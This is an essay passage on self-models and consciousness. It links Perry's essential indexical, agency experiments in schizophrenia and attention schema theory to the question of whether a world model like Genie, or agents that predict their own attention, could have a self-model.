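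Perry then imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He sees his own reflection, mistakes it for the other shopper and says, truly, "he is making a mess". This belief is about himself and comes from looking at himself, but it makes him speed up. Learning that John Perry is making a mess wouldn't necessarily help, because it would lead him to check his cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

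In another of his examples, the author of a hiking guide gets lost in the wilderness his book describes. He knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake, but he doesn't move until he realises that the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake. Genie could be in a similar position if its training videos included a documentary about Genie. The network might learn to generate convincing footage of DeepMind's engineers explaining how it works, without connecting the explanation to its own operation.

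Perry's solution is to separate what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, although each has a belief about a different person. In that state, each can be expected to look in their own cart. Perry's account identifies the state partly by the behavior it leads to, which makes the account useful for judging a network that can't say "I".

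Some philosophers deny that words like "I" mark anything special. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Cappelen and Dever's 2013 claim that "the entire topic is an illusion", and sides with Perry against them. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that some indexicals are essential. Other critics doubt that acting requires an inner counterpart of "I". But both sides can agree that the shopper behaved differently once he realised the torn sack was his own, and the third requirement needs only that difference in behaviour.

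| Case | Is the model about whoever has it? | Does it regulate them? | Do they treat it as about themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry following the trail | Yes | No | No |
| The doctor with patient 14's file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perry after he realises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genie with a model of a recorded player | No | No | No |

By this standard, even the phone has a self-model of a sort, because a low battery estimate directly causes it to dim its own screen. It can't make the doctor's mistake, because it doesn't track any other phone's battery. Self-models this simple are common, so theories of consciousness require something more specific. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's "phenomenal self-model", for example, is a conscious representation of the whole system, including its body, feelings and thoughts. It is also "transparent", meaning the system can't recognise it as a model and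 so seems to itself to be directly in touch with a self.

### Actions without an owner

Genie's model of a player, if it has one, does not meet the first requirement because the player is someone other than Genie. However, the brain may represent many actions without specifying whose they are. Marc Jeannerod and Elisabeth Pacherie argued in 2004 that a person can be aware of an intention without being aware of whose it is, which they called a "naked intention". Your brain might represent reaching for a cup in the same way whether you do it or watch a friend do it. A separate process would then assign the action to you or to your friend. On this view, a model of oneself differs from a model of another agent only in that assignment.

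Georgieff and Jeannerod had described such a process in 1998, in *Beyond consciousness of external reality*, and called it the "Who?" system. They reviewed brain scans showing that some of the same areas of the cortex are active when people act and when they watch someone else act. If both cases share a representation, it can't by itself show who is acting. The paper also describes experiments where healthy people monitored their own movements poorly and had trouble recognising them.

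Some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else is controlling their movements. Daprati, Franck and colleagues (1997), in *Looking for the agent*, tested whether 30 patients and 30 healthy people could recognise their own hands. Each participant made a hand movement while a screen showed either their own hand or another person's, which made the same movement or a different one. The participant then said whether the hand was theirs. Patients who had hallucinations or delusions found this harder than patients without hallucinations, and they tended to claim the other person's hand as their own.

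A later experiment tested 24 patients, six of whom had delusions of influence, and 29 healthy people. Participants moved a joystick while a mirror showed them a virtual hand in place of their own. Sometimes the virtual hand moved late or in a slightly different direction. When the hand was late, both groups of patients made more errors than the healthy participants. When the direction was wrong, the patients with delusions of influence again differed from the healthy participants, but this result is fragile because there were only six of them.

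The errors in Daprati's experiment are the opposite of what the delusion would suggest. Patients with a delusion of control disown their own movements, while the patients in the experiment claimed movements that weren't theirs. Garbarini, Mastropasqua and colleagues (2016), in *Abnormal Sense of Agency in Patients with Schizophrenia*, similarly summarise the earlier evidence as a tendency to attribute other people's actions to oneself. A faulty "Who?" system could make both kinds of error, but the experiments don't explain why the delusion takes the form it does.

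According to *Bodily Experience in Schizophrenia* (2016), people need a sense of their own body to judge whether a moving hand is theirs, so some errors in these judgements may come from a disturbed sense of the body instead of a disturbed sense of who is acting. *Sense of body ownership and body agency in schizophrenia* (2022) adds that explicit judgements can't show whether the fault is in a patient's senses or in how the patient interprets what they sense.

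The evidence therefore supports only the claim that people can perceive a movement clearly and still be wrong about who made it. It doesn't establish that the brain first forms an intention without assigning it to anyone. Some philosophers reply that acting feels like one's own doing from the start, before any process identifies who is acting. If they are right, the brain doesn't build a sense of self by assigning an owner to a neutral representation of an action.

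### Whether a latent action is a naked intention

Genie's codes resemble naked intentions because they don't specify an agent. If code 5 stands for a jump, it stands equally for a jump that a woman recorded in 2019 and one that an engineer requested five years later. Garrido and colleagues transferred codes from a walking man to a ball, which shows that such a code may depend little on who or what is moving.

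But an intention has an aim. Reaching for a cup differs from reaching past it, even if the first tenth of a second looks the same. A Genie code covers only that tenth of a second and represents the visible change, whether or not anyone intended it, so at most it represents a movement without specifying an aim or an agent.

Suppose engineers nevertheless added a "Who?" system to Genie. It would need a list of possible owners of a movement, evidence for choosing between them, and a way for the choice to affect what happened next. In a game with two foxes, it could assign each movement to the left or right fox. This might improve prediction, since the two players could have different habits. It would also move Genie further up the scale of agent representation, because the simulator would have to track two agents.

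But neither fox is Genie. The human brain can use the same representation for "me" and "you" because it sometimes performs an action and sometimes watches someone else perform it. Genie uses the same codes for players and users, but it never jumps or runs itself, so the option "me" would have nothing to apply to. Drawing a frame is the closest Genie comes to acting, and it could in principle learn to tell the frames it drew from the picture the user supplied. But no latent action stands for drawing a frame, so assigning owners to latent actions wouldn't teach Genie this distinction.

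A robot that steers by latent actions would have movements to assign to itself or to someone else. The same code can stand for a person's movement when the robot watches that person, or for a movement of the robot's own arm when its policy picks the code. Copies of its commands, like the efference copies in the brain, would be evidence about whose movement it was. An experimenter could repeat Daprati's test by showing the robot either its own arm or an identical arm that usually made the same movements. If the other arm swerved and the robot corrected its own arm in response, it would have mistaken the other arm's movement for its own.

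### Other people's attention and one's own

Attention schema theory makes a stronger claim about how modelling others relates to modelling oneself, because it is directly about consciousness. When you attend to an apple, the apple influences your memory and behaviour more than the things around it do. But according to *The attention schema theory* (2015), by Graziano and Webb, attending to the apple gives the brain no basis for concluding that it is aware of the apple. The theory proposes that awareness is the "attention schema", the brain's model of its own attention.

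As Butlin and colleagues explain the theory, you experience seeing an apple if your schema represents that you are attending to an apple, and this model can misrepresent what you are attending to.

*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) separates attention schema theory into two steps. The first starts from evidence that something can attract a person's attention without their being aware of it, but people control their attention better when they are aware. The theory explains this by the schema's role in steering attention. The second step claims that people rely on the information in the schema when they say "I am aware of the apple". The schema leaves out the neural machinery, which would explain why people describe awareness as private and apparently non-physical. This second step is more open to dispute. Butlin and colleagues note that one could read the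 theory as explaining consciousness away, although one can also read it as a list of what consciousness requires.

Michael Graziano and Sabine Kastner proposed in 2011 that the brain computes other people's awareness with "the same machinery that computes information about our own awareness" (quoted in the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*). In their account, the brain represents "X is aware of Y", where X can be a friend or itself. *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention* reports that a region towards the back of the brain contributes to modeling both one's own attention and other people's. It also argues that a useful model of someone else's attention must include more than the direction of their gaze, such as how quickly attention tends to move from one item to the next.

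A simulator could use a model of the player's attention. A player watching a coin overhead may be slow to jump when an enemy approaches. A video generator that predicted these late jumps might do so by representing what the player was attending to. If the same machinery models other people's attention and one's own, has the generator acquired an attention schema?

Genie's generator may have acquired a model of the player that could serve as a model of itself. But that model would use information from footage of the player to determine when the character jumps. To satisfy AST-1, it would have to use information from the network's own attention, and its output would have to change that attention. For instance, it might predict that a flashing sign was about to draw the network's attention away from the character, and compensate in advance. Even if the generator has the abilities needed to model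 its own attention, it would still have to form that model.

Genie's dynamics model contains attention layers, so it has attention that a schema could represent. Its later layers process the output of earlier ones and could conceivably have learned something about how those layers distribute attention. But Genie's training never rewarded it for predicting its own attention, and its design includes no component for doing so. Finding a schema would take the same kind of evidence as finding a player's goal. A probe would have to read the state of the network's attention from some other part of the network, and editing that part would have to change where the network attends.

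### Networks that predict their own attention

Researchers have built networks that do include such a component. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) gave an artificial agent the simple task of steering a spotlight of visual attention. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agent did much better with a simple model of its own attention than without one. This supports the claim that a schema helps with control.

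Liu and colleagues then tried five ways of combining attention with an internal model. In the first there was no separate model. In the next three, the model came before attention, came after it, or ran alongside it. In the fifth, which corresponds to attention schema theory, a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) learned to predict what the agent's attention would produce. Training reduced the error

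loss = (predicted output of attention − actual output of attention)²

The same network also produced a mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplied the attention scores:

new score = old score × mask

A zero in the mask stopped the agent from attending to that part of its input. The network therefore both predicted and controlled the agent's attention, as AST-1 requires.

The agents worked in teams on a grid, where they saw only their surroundings and had to avoid ghots that wandered at random. Over ten training runs, the version with the schema earned the highest rewards, and it also did best in a second game about cleaning a maze. But Liu's team call the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal". They also tested variants of the fifth version. The two best were one whose mask acted on attention itself and one that passed the predicted attention on to the policy.

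Liu's agent appears to satisfy AST-1, at least in a simple form. It treats its model as being about itself, as the phone does, because the model receives information only about the agent's own attention and controls only that attention. Calling such a small agent conscious on this basis would be implausible.

In theory, an agent with a schema should also be better at inferring what its teammates are attending to. Liu's team measured only rewards, which could have risen for other reasons. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested the inference directly in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, basing their test on an earlier experiment in which people watched a spotlight move over a picture. The spotlight followed either a person's recorded eye movements or the same positions in a random order. People could tell the two apart better than chance without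 feedback, so they must have some knowledge of how attention normally moves.

In the version for networks, a "sender" first learned to sort pictures, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Farrell and colleagues recorded its attention as it sorted them and made a scrambled copy of each record. A "receiver" had learned to sort pictures from different categories. The researchers then trained only the receiver's final part, using labelled examples, to tell real records from scrambled ones. Some senders and some receivers had an attention schema, which they had learned by predicting their own attention during the picture task. The table shows how often the receivers were right, where guessing would give 50%.

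| | Receiver without a schema | Receiver with a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender without a schema | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| Sender with a schema | 70.6% | 80.9% |

A schema in the receiver raised its accuracy by 10.3 percentage points when the sender also had one, but by only 1.8 points when the sender didn't. A schema in the sender raised the receiver's accuracy more, by 26.3 points when the receiver had one and 17.8 when it didn't. Learning to predict its own attention therefore made a network much easier to read and better at reading networks that had learned the same thing, but barely better at reading others. Human players differ from Genie far more than these networks differed from each other, so the experiment gives little reason to expect much transfer between modelling Genie and modelling a player.

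Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network becomes simpler and more regular when it has to predict itself, as an earlier study of self-modelling networks found. The records from senders with a schema had already passed through a mask that set some scores to zero, so a less interesting explanation may also be that the mask made real records easier to distinguish from scrambled ones.

Extra complexity doesn't seem to account for the results, since networks with a schema were no better at the original picture task or at learning a second one. The first null result also means that the schema did not detectably improve how the network used its own attention, which is the benefit the theory started from. The picture task may have been too easy to require much control of attention.

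In the last experiment, two networks coloured the same picture at the same time. They shared a reward that rose with each newly coloured pixel and fell when both chose the same pixel, so each had to anticipate the other. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when only one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed teams, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues conclude that having a schema mainly made a network easier to predict.

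More recent work has focused on control. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) adds a module to a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The module represents recurring patterns of attention with a set of codes, each of which groups inputs that call for a similar pattern. These codes are a little like Genie's, but they represent how the network distributes its own attention.

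All these networks learned to model their own attention first, and any benefit for understanding others came afterwards. For Genie, the order would have to be reversed. Researchers could test this by training a network to judge other networks' attention, then checking whether a probe could read the network's own attention from the part that made those judgements. If editing that part also changed where the network attended, then learning about others would have produced a self-model. If the network only learned to predict its own attention faster than an untrained one, that would show just that the two skills have something in common.

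### Taking the fox for oneself

Video game players say "I died" when the fox they control falls onto the spikes. Perhaps a simulator that has learned to treat one figure as special, because that figure responds to the latent action codes, could also come to mistake the figure for itself. This would be the opposite of Perry's mistake, which was to take his own reflection for somebody else.

People can partly make this mistake in the laboratory. In a 2007 experiment by Bigna Lenggenhager and colleagues, including Metzinger, participants wore goggles that showed live video of their own backs, filmed from two metres behind. An experimenter stroked each participant's back, so they felt the strokes and saw them on the figure in front. When the felt and seen strokes matched in time, participants tended to feel as if the figure were their own body. The experimenters then moved them away and asked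 them to walk back to their original position without seeing. They stopped too close to where the figure had appeared. The effect was weaker when the seen strokes lagged behind the felt ones. It also occurred with a mannequin, but not with a plain block.

These participants already had a sense of where their bodies were, and the illusion shifted it. The shift depended on the touch they felt matching the touch they saw, so it required information about their bodies from outside the video. The illusion failed with the block, which suggests that what they already knew about the shape of a body limited what they could accept as theirs. Even the measurement depended on a self-model, because participants needed an idea of where they had been in order to walk back there.

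Genie has no second source of information to match with the picture, and no sense of its own location that the fox could displace. Someone who mistakes a figure for themselves must represent both the figure and themselves. The dynamics model may well represent the fox as the thing under control, but that representation would be about the fox and the user, and nothing in Genie's training would lead the network to connect it with itself.

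A system can acquire its first self-model without already having one and without mistaking anything for itself. For example, an agent that plays inside Genie with its own forward model might earn a reward for keeping the fox alive. If we count the fox, its virtual body, as part of the agent, then the agent's model of where the fox is and what threatens it is a model of part of the agent, which the agent uses to protect that part. This self-model would belong to the agent, not to Genie.

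The third requirement would still need a test. One could train the agent in scenes with two identical foxes, where its commands move only one fox at a time and control sometimes passes to the other without any visible sign. A second program would move the other fox, usually in the same way. A spike would then fall towards one of the foxes. An agent that treated its model as a model of itself should dodge only when the spike threatened the fox it currently controlled. If it also dodged when the spike threatened the other fox, it would be making the same kind of mistake as the patients who claimed another person's hand.
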